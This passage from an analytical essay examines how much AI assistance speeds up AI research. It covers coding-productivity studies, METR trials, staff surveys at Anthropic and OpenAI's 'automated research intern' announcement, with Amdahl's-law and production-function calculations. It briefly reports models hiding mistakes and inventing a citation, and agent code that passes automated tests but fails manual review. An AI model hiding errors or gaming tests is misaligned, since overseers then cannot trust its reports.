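Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that comes after it. With a value this low, more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other, so even an unlimited supply of code would lead to only a limited increase in releases.

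The number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished work, because a team that publishes a new version every month will do so however much work it puts into each. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps appeared faster in three of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. This could mean that the extra apps were poor, or that people had not yet found them.

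The study leaves out software that companies write only for themselves, which includes most of the code an AI laboratory's researchers write. A laboratory does not have to find customers for an internal tool, so it may lose less of the gain than an app developer does. But it still has to turn code into experiments and experiments into a better model, and these steps also need people.

### Reviewers fall behind

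*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where people wrote code faster than their colleagues could check it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The study analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026.

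To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that by the end of the period, AI had made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the increase may have come from changes that affected the whole company at once. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI. They do not seem to have gamed the target, since pull requests became larger rather than smaller. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

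The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39 percent | about 21 percent |
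| With an automated AI review | about 19 percent | about 84 percent |

The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not suddenly drop. This evidence would not reveal slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. It is also less reassuring for a research laboratory, because faulty software often breaks visibly, while a wrong conclusion about which training method works better may look correct.

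AI developers also seem to review less of the code that AI helps to write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed one. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed fell below 30 percent. But colleagues had reviewed only about half of these contributors' work in early 2024, before they had such agents, so AI can explain only part of the low rate.

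### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay between use and effect arises because people have to change how they work. When a firm adopts an important technology, it first has to train staff, build supporting software and reorganise. This takes time and money but produces nothing the firm can sell, so measured productivity stagnates or falls. Later the firm benefits from what it has built, and productivity rises above its old level. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve* because the dip and later rise look like a J on a graph.

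At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, with no visible dip, and took about nine months to double. Developers were learning to use the tools while the tools improved, and the study could not separate these two causes. The gain was also much larger in newer code. AI raised output by an estimated 44 percent in projects begun in 2022 or later, compared with 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance.

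Counting pull requests also leaves out much of the cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. It spent more than ten times as much on the tool per pull request as before. A measure that subtracted this expense and the time developers spent learning might show a dip that doesn't appear in the number of pull requests.

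METR did find a slowdown in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, let them choose tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the result as a snapshot of AI at that time in one setting. METR also gave a few of the tasks to an agent working alone. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review, so a developer who relied on it would have had a lot to fix.

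The trial is now useful mostly as a warning that people can misjudge their own speed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits needed 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

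The real gain was probably larger than measured, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI for $50 an hour, a third of what METR had paid in the first trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to report how long each task took.

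METR concluded that its data were too unreliable to measure the current effect and began redesigning the study. The experiment had become harder to run because developers valued AI more. A laboratory that tested its own researchers this way would face the same difficulty, and it would also lose valuable work whenever it kept the best tools from them.

### Were Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

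Without such experiments, companies often ask their employees to estimate AI's effect. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was that the model quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder. But in the system card, a technical document published with the model in April, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling.

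Greenblatt, whose scale of labor speed-up appeared earlier, doubted that the fourfold figure measured labor speed-up. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he distinguishes two meanings of the claim. It might mean a fourfold labor speed-up, equivalent to employees doing everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Or it might mean that employees would need four times as long to do their present tasks without AI. The second measure can give a much higher figure than the first.

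Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours thinking, and AI makes her coding ten times as fast. She can now finish her old week's work in 22 hours, which makes her about 1.8 times as fast. If she spends the remaining 18 hours on more coding, she produces code that would once have taken 180 hours. Her whole week's work would then take 220 hours without AI, so she could truthfully report doing 5.5 times as much work. But if the extra code is almost worthless, she is still only about 1.8 times as productive in any sense that matters to the laboratory.

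Kwa gives examples of such code from METR. Colleagues have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check, neither of which they would have done by hand. This work has some value, since people choose to spend time on it, but an hour of it is worth much less than one would guess from the number of lines. METR (2026) tried to account for this in a survey of AI users by asking separately about speed and the value of what they produced.

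People who study the question gave widely different estimates of the labor speed-up at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Greenblatt's best guess was a factor of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Kwa estimated about 2.5, counting only help from coding agents. He started from the eightfold rise in merged code, assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, and allowed for AI being less help with the most important code. He also warned that AI may write more lines than a person for the same function, and that some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Anthropic itself thought the real gain was somewhat lower than its staff's median answer.

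Epoch AI has tried a measure that does not rely on employees' opinions, using the public code of OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor merged changes estimated to require more than 24 hours of such work. No one could do that unaided, so this is good evidence that AI lets individuals produce more code. But the measure does not show whether anyone would have thought the code worth those hours.

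Even if we knew how much faster each employee worked, we would not know how much faster the company makes progress. Employees share computing power and wait for one another's decisions, so if everyone writes code four times as fast but one overloaded group approves all large experiments, the company may hardly speed up. Greenblatt thought that a genuine fourfold labor speed-up would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a labor speed-up of around fivefold. Kwa thought a doubling would take about 3.5-fold. Anthropic's system card said it would take roughly ten times the uplift the company had observed, which would be about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. This disagreement is larger than the one over the survey, and interviewing more employees would not resolve it.

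Later evidence suggests that Greenblatt was right to distrust the survey but expected too little of AI. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's best guesses for October imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, while employees were reporting a twelvefold gain in their own productivity. If both figures are roughly right, the gain employees reported was about seven times the speed-up in the company's progress.

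### The order of events can reverse

AI research consists of many tasks, and a system that helps with most of them can speed up research before it can do all of them, or even the most important ones, alone. Automation therefore need not follow the sequence people often imagine, in which a system becomes able to do researchers' work, laboratories hand the work over, and progress then speeds up. That sequence partly holds for a single task, since a laboratory can't successfully delegate a task to a system that can't do it.

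This seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026, where AI sped up progress mainly by assisting researchers, while the most important work still needed people. Kwa quotes the April system card, which had already described the acceleration as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". The effect therefore came before AI could replace researchers or had replaced them.

The case that the effect came first is stronger than the case for any particular speed-up, because it requires only that AI has made some measurable difference. Even at the bottom of METR's range, with AI responsible for only half the increase, Anthropic's progress would be 13 percent faster than without it. The usual order would hold only if AI had contributed almost nothing or Anthropic already had a system that could replace its researchers, and the public evidence gives little support to either.

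Organisations can also deploy AI for work it cannot yet do well. The software company that automated its code reviews did so before there was much evidence that AI could review code well. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools, according to He and colleagues. If the automated reviewers turn out to miss serious faults, the company will have handed over work that the system could not do. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake with its experiments, especially if it has far more results than its staff can check. Using AI can even slow work down, as it did for the developers in METR's first trial.

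The usual sequence may still hold for the changes that matter most. Assistance might make progress 1.3 or two times as fast, but a tenfold speed-up may require AI to take over the decisions and checks still left to people. The evidence from GitHub favours this view, because human work limited the gain at every stage after the first. If so, research would speed up modestly before AI can replace researchers, but a very large acceleration would come afterwards.

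It is not clear at what point research would speed up. People might still be needed, but for only a few decisions a week, in which case AI assistance alone could speed up a laboratory's research a lot. Or their decisions might depend on details they can learn only by doing the work themselves, so delegating more of it would make the decisions worse. Anthropic's experience up to October 2026 fits both possibilities, because people there still supervised everything its models did in research.

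## How do claims slide from one meaning to another?

People often take evidence for one definition of AI research automation as evidence for another. In 2026, they took what AI can do as evidence of what it does, and what it does as evidence that research is faster. They also took one person's speed as evidence of a whole laboratory's, and a high level of automation as evidence that progress keeps accelerating.

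OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) mixes all three definitions. In it, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is about capability, but most of the evidence is about deployment, and the title refers to an effect.

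### An ability with a job title

A reader of eWeek's headline *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* might assume that a system now does a job that a person used to do, because an intern is normally someone who holds a post. OpenAI's definition requires only that the system *can* do the tasks. The article itself is more careful, and describes agents that do limited pieces of work while people decide what needs doing.

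The goal has also had several names. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an "intern-level AI research assistant", according to eWeek. By March, Heaven (2026) was describing an "autonomous AI research intern" in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. The first phrase implies assistance and the second implies autonomy, while OpenAI's September definition lies between the two.

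OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out. OpenAI did not state a pass mark, such as a success rate on tasks that take several days. Its most relevant evidence is its agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them, which generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks would take a person a working day at most, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days.

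The interventions show that the intern often can't work alone, though OpenAI may still have met its goal because the definition allows for human direction. The figure also leaves out failures. For example, if agents succeeded at half of these tasks and needed help with 60 percent of their successes, they would complete only 20 percent unaided. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so agents may do worse on vaguer work.

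To show that the system does an intern's job, OpenAI would have to report how many multi-day tasks its researchers now give to agents and how often they can use the results without redoing the work.

### Days of effort and days of output

Most of OpenAI's other figures measure activity, which can increase for reasons that have little to do with better research:

| What OpenAI reported for mid-August 2026 | What else could raise the figure |
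|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Slower agents, or more failed attempts |
| Over $600 of agent use a day by the median researcher, at the prices outside customers pay | More expensive models, or wasteful use |
| The most experiments per active experimenter since January 2025 | More computing power |

Two days after OpenAI published these figures, Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Fortune) that OpenAI's agents "produce more than three days of research output" for each day its researchers work. OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent-workdays "of effort". An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent achieves anything. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to about 1.6, even though researchers would get their results sooner. Converting the 3.1 into days of human output would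 require knowing how much agents achieve in an hour.

Kahn also quotes OpenAI's original wording and reports its main qualifications, but his account changes two other details. He writes that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed technical help, whereas OpenAI said that several teams saw attendance fall and one stopped holding them. He also writes that some tasks took agents four to eight hours, when OpenAI meant the time a person would need. Agents usually work faster than people, so a task that takes an agent eight hours would probably take a person much longer. Both changes make OpenAI's automation look more advanced than its own account does.

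Other figures could understate what agents contribute. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but planning takes few words. A decision to abandon a project might fit in one paragraph, while the code for a minor experiment runs to hundreds of lines.

OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. It adds that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could explain some of the extra experiments. For the effect itself, it relies on an "impression many of us have internally" that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. The impression may well be right, but it isn't enough to support the title. OpenAI could have shown how quickly its training methods improved before and after researchers adopted agents, and estimated how much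 of any change came from having more chips for experiments.

### One researcher and the whole laboratory

Stories about individual researchers are persuasive because they describe real work. In November 2026, Rodriguez quoted an Anthropic researcher who had seen promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". She used such accounts as part of her evidence that AI is speeding up the company, but said they would not be convincing alone.

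Suppose a hundred researchers each find ten promising ideas this way, but the laboratory has only enough chips to test 200 of them at scale, so the other 800 have to wait. The laboratory still gains if its staff can pick the best 200, but it does not progress ten times as fast.

Individuals also differ greatly in how much they use AI. At OpenAI, researchers at the 90th percentile use more than $7,000 worth of agents a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher. A heavy user's account may therefore not reflect even a typical colleague's experience.

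Working faster is also different from producing more value. In the survey that METR published in May 2026, the median answers were that AI had made participants three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects this is because they had in mind earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

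A laboratory would have better evidence if it recorded when each idea was first proposed and when it entered a major training run. It could then check whether useful ideas now reach training runs more often or in less time. These records would include the waiting and failed tests that a researcher may forget when describing a good week.

### Faster, or faster and faster?

People use "accelerating" both for progress that has become faster and for progress that keeps getting faster. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 15 points a year on an index and, with AI's help, now gain 30. If they also gain 30 points in each of the next two years, AI has doubled the pace, but the pace is no longer rising. If the pace kept doubling every year, the gains would be 30, 60 and then 120 points.

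Some of the most alarming claims of November 2026 depend on the pace of progress continuing to rise, and a reader who remembers only the dates will miss the conditions attached to them. Rodriguez describes how two years of progress might come to take six months, then three months, then six weeks, but only if the speed-up keeps climbing. On 9 November, Mowshowitz wrote that a "naive extrapolation" put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

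A high level of automation might not sustain a doubled pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a laboratory that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. AI then has to contribute more and more labor to maintain the new pace. If automation stopped at a high level, progress could speed up for a while and then slow down again.

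Showing that the pace is still rising would require estimates of the progress multiplier for several consecutive periods. METR saw some signs of a recent rise at Anthropic, but it had data on only a few models. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez reports, attributes part of the apparent acceleration to a one-time jump from the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos. He finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before once that jump is taken into account. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were only the unredacted part of METR's case and not the main reason for its conclusion. This is a fair defence of the doubling, but it gives the public no way to check whether the pace is still rising.

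### AI that builds its successor

Press reports often combine several of these slides. In mid-September 2026, Scripps News opened a report with the claim that AI "is increasingly building the next version of itself", and attributed it to disclosures by two laboratories. One was Anthropic's announcement that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research under human supervision. The other, from OpenAI, described six incidents in which models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, such as hiding mistakes or inventing a citation, and did not measure automation. Scripps explains this difference later in the article, which contradicts its opening sentence.

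Scripps also made one of Anthropic's figures sound weaker than it was. It reported that 90 percent of the company's research involves Claude "in some capacity", which could mean only an occasional question. Anthropic had put more than 90 percent of the work at or above the level where Claude does large parts of a task. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* likewise called the intern's work "menial tasks", although that work takes a skilled researcher several days.

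Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) has a dramatic headline but an accurate summary. For example, it explains that the four-to-eight-hour tasks are ones "expected to take a person" that long. Someone who shared only the headline would pass on the prediction without the qualifications.

Coverage of METR's November assessment varied in the same way. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* describes the finding well, since "with help from" allows for human work and other causes. Rodriguez began with "AI is now building AI twice as fast", but METR had found that *Anthropic* was improving its AI about twice as fast, mostly with AI as an assistant, and that other causes might account for a fifth of the acceleration. Rodriguez gave METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and most of these details later. Anthropic co-founder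 Sam McCandlish was more cautious in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, writing that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The claim that AI is building its successor would be literally true only if an AI system chose the methods for a new model, tested them, ran the training and fixed what went wrong, all without people directing it. In August 2026, Anthropic placed none of its research at the fully autonomous level.

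### When is loose talk accurate enough?

One could argue that these distinctions matter little because AI's abilities, use and effects usually grow together. Cotra's calculation is the best support for this view. She estimates that for AI to double the pace of overall progress, it must make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally to algorithmic progress, the labor speed-up has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas have run out faster than usual for several months, so Cotra puts the speed-up now needed at perhaps ten times, compared with the roughly twelve times that Anthropic's staff had reported.

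If the two figures agree, one could estimate the effect from staff reports, and vice versa. But Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends on how much labor contributes to algorithmic progress. If labor counted for a third instead of half, the first estimate would be the cube, or 8 to 27 times. The dates also don't match well. The twelvefold gain is for Anthropic's best internal model, while the doubled pace is an average over a year in which staff mostly had weaker models. A few months earlier, staff had reported half that gain for Claude Mythos 5.

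Leaving the definition unspecified is safest when a claim concerns only the direction of change, in one laboratory, over a period when little else changed. Claude did more of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 than in the spring, staff reported larger gains, and METR thought AI's contribution to the pace of research had grown. Someone can therefore say that AI is increasingly speeding up research at Anthropic without specifying a definition and still be right. But none of these figures can substitute for another when the size of the change matters or when laboratories are compared.

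They can also diverge quickly when a laboratory changes its rules. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Someone who looked only at the Astra figure would have seen a dramatic slowdown. Even the total doesn't show how much research slowed, because the work on other models may have been less useful.

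### What to ask about a claim

A reader can avoid most of these mistakes by asking a few questions about any announcement:

- Did someone test what the system can do, count how people use it, or measure how fast models improved?
- If the claim gives a percentage, is it a percentage of code, tasks, working hours or something else?
- Does it describe one enthusiastic user, a typical researcher or the whole laboratory?
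- How often did people have to step in, and does the figure include the tasks that failed?
- Would the figure go up if the AI became better at research? Agents' running time might go down.
- What else changed over the same period, such as the number of staff or chips?
- Who made the measurement, and could anyone outside the company check it?
- For how many dates is there a figure? Two are enough to show that something has grown, but it takes at least three to tell whether the growth is speeding up.

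## How does a share of automated work become faster progress?

Automating a share of the work speeds up the staff, who then find better training methods sooner, and those methods make models improve faster. Some of the gain is lost at each step, so automating a quarter of a laboratory's work should not double its pace. Two findings about Anthropic therefore seem incompatible: Claude led 26 percent of the company's research in August 2026, and METR judged that by October its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

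### From a share of the work to faster staff

Suppose a team has 100 hours of work to do, and AI takes over 26 hours of it and finishes instantly. The team still has 74 hours of work, so it is 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. If AI instead does its part ten times as fast as people would, that part takes 2.6 hours, and the team is 1.31 times as fast.

Let *f* be the share of labor time that AI speeds up, counted in the hours people would need without it. Let *s* be how many times faster that part gets done, and *L* the labor speed-up for the whole job. Then:

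*L* = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

This is Amdahl's law. The part that AI doesn't touch, 1 − *f*, sets a ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*) on the speed-up:

| Share of labor time sped up (*f*) | *L* if AI does it ten times as fast | *L* if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50 percent | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 100 |

AI's speed hardly matters while the automated share of work is small, but near full automation both its speed and each further percentage point matter a great deal. If AI works instantly, going from 98 to 99 percent doubles the labor speed-up, just as going from zero to 50 percent does. An economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats two effects of better technology separately. Each chip can do more research work, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

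Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps doing its tasks in the same proportions. Real researchers do more of whatever has become cheap. Kwa allowed for this when he estimated the labor speed-up at Anthropic from its merged code. Let *β* be the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, *g* how many times faster they now code, and *σ* how easily extra code makes up for a lack of other work, such as thinking or writing. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, then:

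*L* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1))

When *σ* is 0, extra code is worthless without more of everything else, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding could then at most double their output, including code. But Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code as before, so Kwa rules out a *σ* of 0. If *σ* were 0.5, reaching that eightfold increase would require them to code 23 times as fast while spending only 17 percent of their time on it. Kwa thinks *σ* is at least 0.5.

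His estimate of *L* barely changes with *σ*, rising from 2.75 when *σ* is 0.5 to 2.91 when *σ* is 2. This is because an eightfold rise means either that coding became much faster while extra code was worth little, or that coding sped up less while extra code was worth more. The estimate depends much more on what the code is worth. If AI needs almost twice as many lines for the same function, and helps less with the most important code, *L* falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Still, for a given *f* and *s*, Amdahl's law gives the lowest answer in this family of formulas, so it is a cautious starting point.

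### From faster staff to better methods

Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and AI does not give them more chips by making them faster. Economists describe how inputs combine with a *production function*. The most common one, the Cobb-Douglas function, looks like this for AI research:

rate of algorithmic progress = constant × labor^*k* × (experiment compute)^(1 − *k*)

Here *k*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of labor. If experiment compute stays the same and labor becomes *L* times as fast, algorithmic progress becomes *A* times as fast, where:

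*A* = *L*^*k*

If labor and compute matter equally, *k* is one half and *A* is the square root of *L*. Doubling both inputs would double the rate of progress, but doubling labor alone would multiply it by only about 1.41. To double algorithmic progress with no extra chips, a laboratory would have to make its labor four times as fast.

In this calculation, speeding researchers up is different from adding more of them. Cotra compares a tenfold labor speed-up to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers experience ten days for each day outside. Ten researchers don't get ten times as much done as one, because they have to divide the work and wait for one another. For example, if output grew with the square root of headcount, a laboratory would need 100 times as many people to match a tenfold speed-up. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. For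 the same reason, the number of agents can't be used as *L*.

### From better methods to better models

Effective compute grows because laboratories use more training compute and because their algorithms become more efficient. Let *w* be the share of that growth that comes from algorithms, with both growth rates compared by their exponents. AI speeds up the algorithmic part *A* times and leaves the growth of training compute alone, so overall progress becomes *P* times as fast, where:

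*P* = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *A*

The next table carries the calculation through from beginning to end, with *k* and *w* both at one half and AI doing its share of the work instantly:

| Share of labor time automated | Labor speed-up | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.35 times | 1.16 times | 1.08 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.21 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
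| 99 percent | 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times |

On these assumptions, if AI took over 26 percent of the work and did nothing else, a year's progress would take about eleven months. To double the pace, AI would have to take over nearly nine tenths of the work and do it instantly. If it worked only ten times as fast as people, it would have to take over about 99 percent.

### What does a doubling imply about labor?

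The same formulas also give the labor speedup needed for a given increase in overall progress. With *w* at one half, doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to triple, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. With *k* at one half, tripling algorithmic progress requires labor to become nine times as fast.

Cotra used the same reasoning for her estimate of 4 to 9 times. She thought a true doubling would need algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a *w* between two thirds and one half. She widened this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

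Other reasonable weights give quite different answers. This is the labor speed-up needed to double overall progress:

| Weight of labor (*k*) | Algorithms supply 2/5 of growth | 1/2 | 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 43 times | 27 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 12 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.55 | 9.8 times | 7.4 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 6.0 times | 4.8 times | 3.7 times |

The weight of 0.55 comes from Greenblatt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70 percent of spending on research and development. That estimate is for technology in general and is probably too high for a leading AI laboratory, which spends a far larger share of its money on chips.

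The table also helps explain why Kwa thought doubling the rate of progress would take a smaller labor speed-up than Greenblatt did, although Kwa used Greenblatt's weights. Kwa's figure of 3.5-fold is the labor speed-up needed to double *L*^0.55, which he treats as the speed-up of research and development as a whole. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), however, describes the same function as a model of software progress. If that is right, the calculation must also include the growth of training compute, and the required labor speed-up rises to 5.3-fold when algorithms supply two thirds of overall progress. This is close to Greenblatt's figure of around fivefold.

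The required labor speed-up also rises as the laboratory uses up the easy ideas. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to double once a year, each doubling took 10 percent more labor than the last, and hiring supplied the extra labor. If efficiency now doubles three times a year, the laboratory is one doubling ahead of its old schedule after six months, and the speed-up it needs has risen from 9 to 9.9 times. The 10 percent is invented, but an adjustment of this kind led Cotra to raise her estimate to about 10 times.

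### Can 26 percent and a doubling both be right?

The 1.08 in the forward calculation counts only the work that Claude leads and assumes that people do the other 74 percent unaided, but Claude does large parts of most of that work under close direction. The two findings are compatible if this assistance speeds up the other 74 percent enough.

How much is enough depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's best guess, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of a doubling, implies a progress multiplier of 1.67. If the 26 percent takes no time at all, and the required labor speed-up is *L*, people must do the rest of the work 0.74 × *L* times as fast as before. With *k* and *w* at one half:

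| Acceleration, and AI's part in it | Progress multiplier | Labor speed-up needed | Speed-up needed in the other 74 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, 80 percent from AI | 1.23 | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 times, 80 percent from AI | 1.67 | 5.4 times | 4.0 times |
| 2 times, all from AI | 2 | 9 times | 6.7 times |
| 3 times, 80 percent from AI | 2.14 | 10.8 times | 8.0 times |

METR's best guess thus requires Claude to make people about four times as fast at work they still direct. With other weights, the required speedup is smaller. If *k* is 0.7 and algorithms supply two thirds of the growth, making people twice as fast is enough.

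It is easy to believe that AI assistance gives a twofold gain, but harder to believe it gives a fourfold one. In the METR survey of AI users published in May, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Many of them presumably had weaker models than Anthropic's staff had in October. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain, well above fourfold. If that were a true labor speed-up, the formulas would give overall progress 2.2 times as fast.

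Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt the twelvefold gain, apart from the weaknesses of the poll. By Anthropic's index, about 9 percent of the work was below the level at which Claude does large parts of a task. If AI did not speed up that 9 percent at all, the labor speed-up could be at most 11 times, even if everything else took no time. A ninefold speed-up would then require people to work about 31 times as fast on the tasks where Claude collaborates. METR's best guess would require them to work about 7 times as fast on those tasks. Claude presumably helps a little with the 9 percent too, which lowers these requirements, but a small amount of slow work can still greatly limit the overall speed-up once everything else is fast.

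These calculations treat the index as a measure of labor time, which it may not be. They also compare a share for August with a pace averaged over a whole year. Allowing for the dates does not make the findings easier to reconcile, because Claude led almost none of the research in February. For much of the year, assistance therefore had to account for nearly all of the difference, unless something other than AI helped, such as more chips for experiments.

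### When chips are hard to replace

The Cobb-Douglas function optimistically assumes that enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips, however severe. A tenfold labor speed-up raises algorithmic progress 3.2-fold, a hundredfold speed-up raises it tenfold, and there is no upper limit. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the opposing view as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. On this view, progress needs large experiments, and past some point extra thinking may not speed it up at all unless the laboratory gets more chips to run them.

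A *constant-elasticity* function can represent either view. Let *C* be how many times more experiment compute the laboratory has than before. Then:

*A* = [*k* × *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *k*) × *C*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The exponent *ρ* sets how well labor and compute can replace each other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), instead. As *ρ* approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Negative values of *ρ* make compute harder to replace.

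With equal weights, an exponent of −1 and no extra chips (*C* = 1), the formula simplifies to:

*A* = 2*L* / (*L* + 1)

A tenfold labor speed-up now makes algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, and no labor speed-up can make it more than twice as fast. This is the same result as automating half the tasks under Amdahl's law, with compute in place of the tasks AI can't do. If algorithms supply half the growth in effective compute, overall progress can be at most 1.5 times as fast.

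The choice of elasticity hardly matters for small labor speed-ups, but it matters more than anything else for large ones. With equal weights and no extra chips, algorithmic progress speeds up by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (*ρ* = −1) | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
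| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

The labor speed-up needed for a doubling is 9 times, but it ranges from about 4 to 43 times when *k* or *w* varies within the ranges above. Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 makes the doubling impossible. Even METR's best guess for AI's own contribution, a multiplier of 1.67, would be impossible, because it requires algorithms to improve 2.3 times as fast.

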